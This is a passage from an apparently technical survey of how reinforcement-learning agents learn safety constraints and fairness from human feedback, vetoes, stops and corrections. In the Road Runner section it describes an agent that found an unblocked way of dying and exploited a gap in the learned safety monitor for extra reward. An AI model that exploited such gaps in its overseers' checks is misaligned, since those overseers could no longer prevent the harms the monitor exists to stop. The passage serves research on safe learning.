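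| Crossing | Beaten, according to the 80% | Beaten, according to the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side, no close pass | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| South side, no close pass | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| North side, close pass | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| South side, close pass | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both safe crossings rank above both unsafe ones, so the shared preference survives pooling. Lin and Brown prove that this holds in general if the penalty is large enough:

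$$K > 2L \max_{s,a,z} |r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. Over $L$ steps, personal taste can favour one trajectory over another by at most $2L$ times its largest value. A single violation then outweighs any difference in taste, every evaluator prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and the safe trajectory always has the higher Borda count.

Their experiments don't meet this condition. In a task called Run, the evaluators compared segments of 64 steps and personal rewards went up to 1 per step, so the penalty would have to exceed 128. Lin and Brown used 10 because larger penalties made it harder for the agents to explore. A penalty of 10 may have been enough for most comparisons, since an unsafe segment can contain several violations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

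The table also shows the problem with pooling. The north side ranks above the south side in both safe and unsafe crossings, so the pooled reward has adopted the majority's taste. Lin and Brown prove that the pooled ranking matches one type's ranking exactly if that type's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{|\mathcal T| - 1}{N_{\min} + |\mathcal T|}.$$

Here $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of trajectories, and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of trajectories that the majority ranks between any two on which evaluators disagree. In the square, the evaluators disagree only about neighbours in the ranking, so $N_{\min} = 0$ and the threshold is $3/4$, although any share above one half would have been enough.

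With thousands of trajectories, the threshold is close to 100% if the evaluators disagree about even one pair of neighbours. The theorem then applies only when the evaluators are almost unanimous, but a much smaller majority can also distort the reward.

Suppose the robot's new job is on the south side. If the designer adds the pooled reward to the new task's reward with a small weight, the robot may still pass too close to people. With a large weight it keeps its distance, but it also drifts to the north side.

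### Composing skills instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown's remedy is to limit what the agent can do and leave the new task's reward unchanged:

1. A neural network reads 16 comparisons from the same evaluator and summarises that person's taste in a code of four numbers. Nobody has to say what type of evaluator it is.
2. The method learns a policy for each code, called a skill. One version, Safe-VPL, first learns a reward for each code and then trains the policy on recorded behaviour. The other, Safe-CPL, fits the policy to the comparisons directly.
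3. For a new task, the skills stay fixed. A high-level policy picks a code at every step, and the corresponding skill chooses the action. Training maximises the new task's reward, with a penalty for unusual codes.

In the square, the robot might use the "north side" skill for the first half of a crossing and the "south side" skill for the second. The evaluators behind both skills dislike close passes, so the robot should avoid them on either side. Like CoCoRL, which is limited by the demonstrations it mixes, the method can't do much that its skills don't already cover. If no skill takes the robot into the alley behind the square, it probably can't deliver there.

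Lin and Brown prove that if every skill is optimal for its learned reward, no combination of skills takes an unsafe action. The proof assumes that a safe continuation exists wherever the agent switches. That assumption may fail if one skill drives a robot fast and turns early while another drives it slowly and turns late, because switching from the first to the second just before a market stall could leave the robot going too fast to turn in time.

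For skills that fall short of the optimum by at most $\Delta$, the expected number of violations is at most $m\Delta/K$, where $m$ is the number of stretches controlled by a single skill and $K$ is the penalty. For an agent that switches skills at each of 1,000 steps, a penalty of 10 and a shortfall of 0.5 give a weak bound of 50 violations.

The method suits hard constraints better than budgets. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a budget of 1. One skill has a cost of 1 at the first step and the other has a cost of 1 at the second, so each stays within the budget. An agent that uses the first skill at the first step and the second skill at the second incurs a total cost of 2. Keeping one skill for the whole episode would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't combine skills.

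Budgets also weaken the standard that evaluators share. If one evaluator tolerates two close passes per crossing and another tolerates five, they both reject a crossing only if it has more than five. The shared standard is then the most tolerant evaluator's, as on a fairness panel that acts only when every auditor objects.

### What happened with balanced and lopsided crowds

Lin and Brown tested the method on six simulated tasks in which robots reach a place, hold a speed or move in a direction. Simulated evaluators favoured a few of the possible goals, such as the four corners of a map, and the agent then had to pursue other goals as well. The table gives averages over the six tasks when every type of evaluator supplied the same amount of data. Reward is relative to an agent that knew the safety penalty, and violations are relative to an agent that ignored safety.

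| Method | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Reward learned from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Pooled reward, equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Composed skills, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Composed skills, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions of the method earned more than 90% of the fully informed agent's reward and, except on Reach, removed about 97% of violations or more. They did worst on Reach, where hazards appear in new places each episode. There, Safe-VPL had 17% as many violations as the agent that ignored safety, and Safe-CPL had 7%. A busy square is probably more like Reach than like a task with a fixed speed limit.

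Comparisons about safety alone gave better results than composed skills, and the method was simpler. They are therefore the better choice when a designer can ask evaluators to judge safety separately. Composing skills is useful mainly when the comparisons already exist and mix safety with taste.

In the test with unbalanced data, one type of evaluator supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. Averaged over ten weights, the pooled reward's task performance fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and its violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Safe-VPL's reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.92 and Safe-CPL's from 0.92 to 0.91, with violations of 0.03 and 0.04 respectively.

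The average over weights somewhat understates how well the pooled reward performs, because one of the ten weights ignores the new task altogether. With balanced data and equal weights, pooling beat composed skills on two of the six tasks, earning more reward without any violations. But a designer who can't measure safety has no good way to find the right weight. In the lopsided test, a low weight led to many violations, while a high one kept the agent safe but earned high rewards only on tasks that matched the majority's preferences.

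Lin and Brown also built a small language task in which an agent chooses between two replies about pets, some of which contain harmful statements. One simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another 20%, and neither user's ranking of birds, dogs and cats matched the new tasks. An agent trained only on the new ranking scored 0.95 but chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. An agent with composed skills scored 0.75 and never chose a harmful reply. Half the test pairs contained a harmful reply, so if that reply was equally likely to be ranked higher or lower than the other, an agent that always avoids harm can score at most 0.75.

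When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preference labels at random, violations increased but the task reward hardly changed. An engineer who monitored only the reward would miss the problem. Safety also got worse when each evaluator provided fewer comparisons. If an evaluator compares only unsafe trajectories, the network can wrongly learn that this person likes the less dangerous one. With more comparisons, that trajectory is more likely to also lose to a safe one.

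All the preferences in the robot and language tasks came from formulas that contained the shared safety penalty. Lin and Brown leave open whether real people's answers contain a similar consensus, and they expect a larger crowd to include more people whose idea of safety differs from everyone else's.

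## Experiments in which people block, stop or correct an agent

Experiments with human supervisors are mostly small, but they give some idea of how much supervision it takes to teach an agent a constraint and how human mistakes affect that constraint. A scripted evaluator can label millions of steps as fast as the simulator runs, while a person supervising a delivery robot gets tired, needs most of a second to judge a move, and sometimes judges it wrongly.

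### Vetoing moves in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent that never takes a catastrophic action, even while it is learning. They call an action catastrophic if the supervisor finds it unacceptable under any circumstances. A learner car that drives too slowly is only driving badly, but hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. Their method has three phases:

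1. For 4.5 hours, a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game and vetoes catastrophic actions before they take effect. A safe action replaces each vetoed one, and the agent gets a penalty instead of the reward.
2. The game pauses while a neural network, called the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's vetoes.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

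The penalty keeps the agent from taking credit for the safe replacements, the problem that Bista raised.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those above a threshold. Letting a catastrophic action through is worse than blocking a safe one, so Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they chose one outcome per game to forbid:

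| Game | Forbidden outcome | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 violations | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 violations | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 violations (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

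In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every violation by other agents, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A designer could therefore collect the vetoes once and reuse the Blocker while testing different learning algorithms.

The supervisor could prevent all of these outcomes at the last moment. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames earlier, so the supervisor would have to be good at the game to prevent the loss.

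### Why penalties alone didn't work

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but weren't blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total reward the agent could earn, so a violation could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, however, the learning algorithm limited every reward and penalty to 1. The unblocked agents had far fewer violations than agents with no oversight, but the rate didn't seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games. They also learned more slowly than the blocked agents and earned less reward.

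In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once an agent learns to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer receives penalties for entering it, and it gradually forgets to avoid it as training continues. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

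To confirm this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone. They switched learning on or off, and had the agent either sample actions from its policy or always take the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
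| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, so random exploration can't be the main cause. An unblocked agent would have to cause an accident every so often to relearn that accidents are bad, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2. If the Blocker fails to block some way of dying at that moment, the agent can learn to exploit it for extra points.

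With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't stop the agent there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

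Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Two of the researchers had done the supervising themselves, so even people who knew exactly what to look for had made mistakes that raised the death rate.

Simulated tests that flip labels at random may underestimate the harm wrong labels can do. A few wrong labels make the learned constraint slightly worse when the agent trains on a fixed dataset, but an agent that keeps exploring and gains reward from violations can find a single gap in the constraint and exploit it repeatedly.

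### How many hours of supervision it takes

The time a supervisor needs is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per decision, $\rho$ is the number of actions the person watches for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per decision, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

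The supervisor could collect examples of catastrophic actions quickly because the new agent made so many mistakes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one action in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken about 110 days. Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching it would take at least a year.

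The supervisor's speed is another limit. The experimenters could slow the games down, but nobody can slow down the pedestrians around a delivery robot. If the robot acts ten times a second, it takes eight actions in the time the supervisor in Pong needed to judge one.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the number of human vetoes. Their agent first learns a model that predicts the result of each action. It then simulates many random sequences of actions, takes the first action of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again. After 200 episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm replaces the planner, starting from the planner's successful runs. A person vetoes actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, which would take about 13 minutes at the pace of the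 Pong supervisor, and then a trained blocker takes over from the person.

They tested this on two small grids where the agent has to reach a goal without entering fire or water. The table gives the number of times the agent entered either during training.

| Agent | Grid with fire | Island with water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
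| Planner first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

Planning and blocking together worked much better than either alone. But a blocker's accuracy on test data poorly predicted how many accidents it would prevent. On the island, the blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the ordinary learner's behaviour caught 96% of unsafe actions in a test set, yet it reduced accidents by only a sixth. The blocker trained on the planner's behaviour caught every unsafe action in its test set, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. As in Road Runner, the agent probably reached situations that were missing from the blocker's data.

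Across four sizes of training set, blockers trained with the planner caught an average of 98% of unsafe actions, and those trained without it caught 98.5%. These figures don't support the claim by Prakash and colleagues that the planner reduced missed unsafe actions on average. Blockers trained with the planner did raise fewer false alarms. With 1,000 steps of training data, 81% of their vetoes were justified, compared with 70% for the others.

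These grids are also very simple. The one with fire has 16 squares and four moves, so a person could check all 64 combinations in a few minutes and list the dangerous ones. The experiment can't show how much supervision a robot in a busy public square would need.

### What an emergency stop reveals

A supervisor who only has to press a stop button doesn't need to judge every action or suggest a better one. Kaufmann and colleagues considered such a stop too uninformative to learn from on its own. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, get more out of it by assuming a formula for how people decide to stop an agent:

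$$P(\text{stop} \mid s,\pi) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

The sum is the danger the supervisor expects if the agent continues from state $s$ with policy $\pi$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how readily the supervisor reacts to danger. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the supervisor's, not the agent's, and measures how far ahead the supervisor looks.

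Suppose the robot is heading straight for a hazard with a cost of 1, and $\alpha = 1$. The formula gives these stop probabilities:

| Steps to the hazard | $\gamma = 0.8$ | $\gamma = 0.97$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The probability applies to each state separately, so on a long approach the overall chance of a stop grows with each step. If the supervisor decides afresh at every step, the chance of having stopped the robot reaches 50% about nine steps before the hazard when $\gamma = 0.8$, and about 127 steps before it when $\gamma = 0.97$. A learner that assumes the wrong $\gamma$ could therefore look for the hazard far from its true location.

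The learner represents states and actions by features and infers costs that make both the stops and the uninterrupted runs likely. The uninterrupted runs show which areas probably aren't dangerous. The agent then maximises reward minus the learned cost, so the cost acts as a fixed penalty.

The size of that penalty depends partly on the value assumed for $\alpha$, because the formula contains only the product of $\alpha$ and the cost. A nervous supervisor watching a minor hazard can therefore produce the same stops as a calm one watching a serious hazard. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 resolves the ambiguity, but if the real supervisor has an $\alpha$ of 2, the learned costs will be twice the true costs.

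Poletti and colleagues tested the learning method in a simulation with one goal and five hazards. An agent that had already learned to reach the goal went through 100 rounds of feedback. It then collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback. A program supplied the stops using the same formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method works when people supply them.

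Poletti and colleagues surveyed 100 volunteers to check the formula. They asked each volunteer to watch nine videos of an agent that hit at most one hazard per video, and to say whether and when they would have stopped it. They then compared the volunteers' stopping times with the formula's predictions for four of the videos. In three of them, the median human stop was close to the predicted time for at least one of the tested values of $\gamma$, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.98. In the second video, none of the values fitted well.

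This is modest support for the formula. It's easier to fit each video when there are several values of $\gamma$ to try, but a learner would have to choose a single value before seeing the answers. Stopping a video also has no consequences, and a supervisor who had to walk over and restart a robot after every stop might well wait longer.

### Corrections that rule out possible constraints

When a supervisor pushes a robot to the left, the learner finds out which direction is safer. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of the push. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans several steps ahead with a known model of its own motion, takes the first action and plans again. This isn't strictly reinforcement learning, since the robot doesn't find its actions by trial and error, but it has the same problem of not knowing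 the constraint.

A plan $\xi$ is allowed if

$$g_\theta(\xi) = \phi_0(\xi) + \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r(\xi) \le 0 .$$

The robot knows the features $\phi_i$ but not the $r$ weights $\theta_i$. It starts with a box of possible weights and uses each correction to rule some of them out. For this it needs a score that combines the task with the safety limit:

$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \kappa \ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big).$$

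$J$ is the time or effort the plan takes, and $\kappa$ is a small weight. Lower scores are better, and the second term rises steeply as the plan approaches the limit.

Xie and colleagues draw two conclusions from a correction. First, the plan was still acceptable when the person stepped in, because it makes no sense to correct a car after it has crashed. This rules out any weights for which $g_\theta(\xi) \ge 0$. Second, the push $a$ was in a direction that improves the score according to the person's own constraint:

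$$\langle a, \nabla_u B(\xi,\theta)\rangle \le 0,$$

where $\nabla_u B$ shows how the score changes as the planned actions change. If someone nudges the delivery robot away from a pedestrian, the robot discards all weights under which the nudge would have made the plan worse. Both conditions are linear in the weights, so each makes a straight cut through the remaining set. The strength of the push makes no difference, which means that a clumsy shove can't cause the robot to overcorrect.

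For its next attempt, the robot uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. The next cut passes through this point, so it can't just trim off a corner. Xie and colleagues prove that it removes at least $1/r$ of the volume. The number of corrections is therefore at most

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r / \mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)} \right\rceil ,$$

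where $\mathrm{Vol}(\Theta_0)$ is the volume of the starting box, $\rho$ is the radius of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person, and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball with radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, a radius of 0.02 and a box with an area of 64, the formula gives 15.6, which rounds up to 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, apparently because they left out $\tau_r$, which is $\pi$ in two dimensions. With simulated corrections, the method succeeded in 11.8 attempts on average, while a method that also used the strength of each push needed about 240. For a simulated robot arm with five weights, the bound is 69 corrections, and the method needed 25 to 30.

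The method can also detect when no weights in the starting box match what the person wants. When this happens, the robot's guesses drift towards the edge of the box. In a pendulum test designed to have this problem, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

Xie and colleagues then had 15 people from Arizona State University correct three robots. In two computer games, participants used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. In the third task, they pushed a real robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving.

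| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Average corrections when successful | Maximum allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 | 25 |
| Arm game | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 | 25 |
| Real arm | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 | 15 |

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of answers that most simulated methods need, partly because the robot already had a model of its own motion and a short list of features. For the real arm, Xie and colleagues suggest that the constraint was less strict than in the games and that people could see the robot better than on a screen. They attribute the arm's slightly lower success rate partly to inexperienced users who were cautious about touching it and partly to noisy or delayed signals.

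Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in these studies. In one drone trial, a participant pressed "up" at the start when the drone should have gone lower, and couldn't undo the mistake because once a cut has removed the right weights, no later correction can restore them. SABRE has the same weakness with its yes-or-no answers, but in these trials real people made the mistakes. Xie and colleagues propose, as future work, making each cut less severe or filtering out suspicious corrections.

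A robot could also succeed in a trial without having learned the whole constraint. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and people corrected it there. The learned boundary matched the top edge well but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone adds a target below the gate. People correct only the mistakes they see, so a delivery robot trained on weekday mornings might learn nothing about how to behave on market day.

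### Letting people decide how cautious a robot should be

People can influence a robot's constraint without supervising it live. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, a program that removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. The shield has an adjustable setting, such as the minimum distance to people. An inner loop trains the agent with the current setting. An outer loop shows people examples of the agent's behaviour and uses their feedback to change the setting before training starts again.

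The aim is for people to perceive the robot as safe. Marta and colleagues argue that formal safety checks usually restrict the agent too much because they assume everything around it is trying to cause an accident. A shield based on perceived safety can be less strict, but it doesn't protect against dangers people don't notice.

In lecture slides on the method, Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, shows how the answers change the setting. People rate the behaviour on a scale from "very unsafe" to "very safe". The method converts each rating into a suggested setting, where "fine" means no change, and combines the suggestions with its previous estimate. If that estimate has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and $n$ suggestions have mean $\bar x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new mean is

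$$\mu_1 = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + n\bar x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the estimate for the delivery robot's minimum distance is 0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Five people's ratings give an average of 0.7 metres, and each rating also has a standard deviation of 0.2. The new estimate is 0.67 metres, and its standard deviation falls to 0.08.

Pek describes a test in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the shield limited use of the main engine. When simulated people gave the feedback, the setting converged even if half of the feedback was random, though it took more episodes. Marta and colleagues also ran two user studies with a mobile robot that moves around people, and report that the method settled on behaviour people perceived as safe.

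Asking more pedestrians makes the average preferred distance more certain, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement. If the standard deviation of 0.2 metres reflects real differences between pedestrians, about half of them will want more than the average distance. If their preferences follow a bell curve around 0.7 metres, a distance of about 0.96 metres would satisfy 90% of them. The designer has to decide whose comfort sets the limit, as with a panel of fairness auditors.

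*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) describes studies of perceived safety in a simulated rescue, in which participants' roles strongly affected how safe they felt. Those who played casualties felt less safe after repeated exposure to the robot. People who watch clips of a robot may therefore rate its safety differently from people it approaches, and a distance that seems fine on the first day may not stay acceptable. The responses also fell into a few user types, so a separate setting for each type might work better than one average setting.

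People can also add constraints after a robot has gone into use. Pek's slides describe a 2022 study by van Waveren, Pek and others on letting non-experts repair a trained policy. When a robot in a simulated kitchen fails, it lists the actions it took and asks what it should have done. The person can forbid an action, suggest a different one or name a substitute ingredient. In another example, a robot delivering coffee kept getting stuck on carpets. It could complete the task only with a shield, a constraint that stopped it from moving onto carpets.

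These repairs are hard constraints that a person states directly, so the learner doesn't have to infer anything. But people can only state them when actions have names they understand, such as "fetch a chopped onion". Few people could say which motor commands a robot arm should avoid. Pek also warns that an incorrect suggestion can produce a repair that doesn't work in other situations.

### How people's ratings differ from simulated ones

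It would be useful to know how far results from simulated evaluators carry over to people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compares real and simulated ratings directly. It cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with anyone other than their authors. The paper is about learning a reward, not a constraint, but the same kinds of ratings could be used to learn a cost.

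Each of the eight participants rated short clips of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, or both. They could use as many rating levels as they liked. The simulated evaluator sorted clips into levels by their true reward, so clips with similar rewards nearly always got the same rating.

Real ratings were much less regular. Participants used between 4 and 12 levels, and some used a level for only one clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, because a person may notice a jerky movement that barely affects the true reward.

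To handle this, the learning method uses only the order of the levels. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by their predicted reward, and reduces the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. With noisy ratings, the method fits the average rating a clip would get. Random mistakes do little harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, but a shared bias can reverse the order.

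Agents trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. That is encouraging, but the task was easier than judging safety. Kharyal and colleagues told participants which behaviours were better, for instance that the arm should move slowly and stay near the target. Nobody can give pedestrians similar instructions for judging how close a robot may come. The participants could also replay clips and skip any they were unsure about.

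Letting participants choose their own scale would also cause more trouble for a constraint, which needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. A rating of 3 means something different on a scale of 4 levels than on a scale of 12. Participants could even add a lower level if they saw a clip worse than any before it. To turn such ratings into a limit, a designer would have to ask each person separately which clips were acceptable.

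## Studies of how people judge fairness

The proofs about fairness assume an auditor who objects to every unfairly treated pair. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) gave real people a similar task. They asked 43 undergraduates which criminal defendants a prediction program should treat alike, then trained classifiers using the answers as constraints.

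The defendants came from COMPAS, a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to examine a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. It covers 5,829 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom were arrested again within two years.

### From an answer to a constraint

Jung and colleagues showed each participant 50 random pairs of defendants and asked whether the program should make the same prediction for both people in each pair. One pair was a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old Black man with ten, both charged with felonies. Participants saw each person's sex, age, race, juvenile record, prior offences and severity of charge, but not whether the person was arrested again. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a participant could ignore race or discount the record of someone from a heavily policed group.

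Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier predicts a new arrest for defendant $i$. If a participant wants $i$ and $j$ treated alike, the classifier must satisfy

$$p_i - p_j \le \gamma + \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} \le \eta,$$

and the same with $i$ and $j$ swapped. Here $\gamma$ is the gap allowed for every pair, $\alpha_{ij}$ is any excess for this pair, $w_{ij}$ is the share of participants who asked for the constraint, and $|A|$ is the number of pairs shown. If two defendants have probabilities of 80% and 50% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. If half the participants asked for equal treatment, the pair adds 0.1 to the sum that $\eta$ limits.

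The framework also accepts one-sided answers, such as "A should do at least as well as B", but participants in the experiment only chose whether a pair needed equal treatment. Jung and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each participant and set $\eta$ to zero, so no pair could exceed $\gamma$.

Training uses one Lagrange multiplier per constraint. When the gap between a pair of defendants' probabilities is too large, the pair's multiplier rises, which increases the penalty for predicting an arrest for the defendant with the higher probability and reduces it for the other. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds the classifier with the lowest total penalty, and the multipliers change again. After about 1,000 rounds, the result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, so the constraint equalises two defendants' chances of a predicted arrest, but their actual predictions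 can still differ.

### How much the answers cost in accuracy

Without any constraint, the best classifier was wrong about 32% of the time. Jung and colleagues then lowered $\gamma$ in steps from 1 to 0 and plotted the error against the permitted gap. For some participants, the curve was nearly a straight line ending at 50% error. The only way to meet their demands was to replace accurate predictions with coin flips, so halving the permitted gap raised the error to about 41%. For others, a large reduction in the gap raised the error only slightly, and the rest were spread in between.

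A classifier that predicts "no new arrest" for everyone would satisfy all 43 participants, but it would be useless to a court because it would be wrong for 46% of defendants. The worst results on the curves are slightly worse than that and just as useless.

Participants who marked more pairs generally caused more error, with a correlation of 0.69 at a permitted gap of 0.3. But among those who marked about 16 pairs, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. The error correlated less strongly, at 0.49, with the number of pairs in which only one defendant was arrested again, although one would expect those pairs to cause most of the error.

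Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints, set $\gamma$ to zero and let the learner select which ones to violate. The learner returned to the lowest possible error with an average violation of about 25%. They interpret this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the conflict with accuracy.

A quarter is less than chance would produce. If the most accurate classifier predicted arrest for 46% of defendants, it would treat about half of all random pairs differently. The participants' idea of who is alike therefore overlapped with the features that predict arrest. A designer still can't simply drop the quarter of constraints that conflict with accuracy, because they are the only ones that change the classifier's decisions. An accurate classifier would satisfy the rest anyway.

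Stricter enforcement of the participants' answers also tended to narrow the gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants, but the effect was weaker for other racial groups. However, the students had no personal stake in the predictions, and Jung and colleagues measured error on the training data. They call the findings preliminary.

### Retraining a lending model on complaints

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues asked members of the public to judge individual loan decisions. In the first study, 58 people spent 20 minutes marking a model's decisions as fair or unfair. In the second, 66 people marked unfair decisions, and after each one the model retrained and they saw its new accuracy and fairness scores. Participants could also change how much weight the model gave to each fact about an applicant.

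When a participant called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed the outcome of that application and added it to the training data. This pushes the model towards the participant's view, but it isn't a constraint because it sets no limit. The table shows the results of retraining one model on all participants' "unfair" labels. The parity ratio is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

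| | Accuracy | Parity: gender | Parity: marital status | Parity: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, before | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Study 1, after | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Study 2, before | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Study 2, after | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The feedback reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did little to improve group fairness, and in the second study it worsened parity for gender and age. When the researchers included the participants' changes to the weights, parity for age fell to 0.53. Seeing the fairness scores evidently didn't lead participants to improve all of them.

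When Taka and colleagues asked their 66 participants what fairness in lending means, 31 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, and 25 chose not disadvantaging protected groups. Only 9 chose treating similar people similarly, which is the definition used in Jung and colleagues' experiment and in the proofs about auditors. Under a method built on pairs of similar people, most participants may therefore have to enforce a definition of fairness they don't share.

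Even people who share a definition of fairness can disagree about who is similar and how large a gap is acceptable. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) studies these questions separately. Ten annotators judged whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were in similar situations, and a later phase dealt with acceptable differences in their scores. The majority decided each pair, and ties counted as "not similar". This tie-breaking rule is a substantial choice because it leaves a pair unprotected when the annotators split five to five.

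### When the program decides again and again

All these participants judged one-off decisions, while a reinforcement learning agent's choices can change the cases it faces later. For example, a defendant kept in jail because of a prediction may lose a job and become more likely to be arrested again. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, note that most fairness research deals with one-off decisions and list fairness in reinforcement learning from human feedback as a research gap.

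Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki (2023), in *FAIRO*, deal with repeated decisions for people who share something, such as a thermostat, and whose wishes change over time. After each decision, their program checks whether the result was close enough to what each person wanted. Person $i$ has a record $c_i = (u_i, v_i)$, where $u_i$ reflects how often they were dissatisfied and $v_i$ how often they were satisfied. Their fairness score is the average similarity between their record and everyone else's:

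$$L_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{c_i \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert}.$$

(The printed formula divides by $N$, but with three people this would cap the score at two thirds, and the reported scores are almost 1.) If two residents got a comfortable temperature 60% of the time and a third only 30%, their scores would be 0.92, 0.92 and 0.84. If all three were comfortable only 10% of the time, each would have a perfect score, so the reward also includes a term for how well the system serves people.

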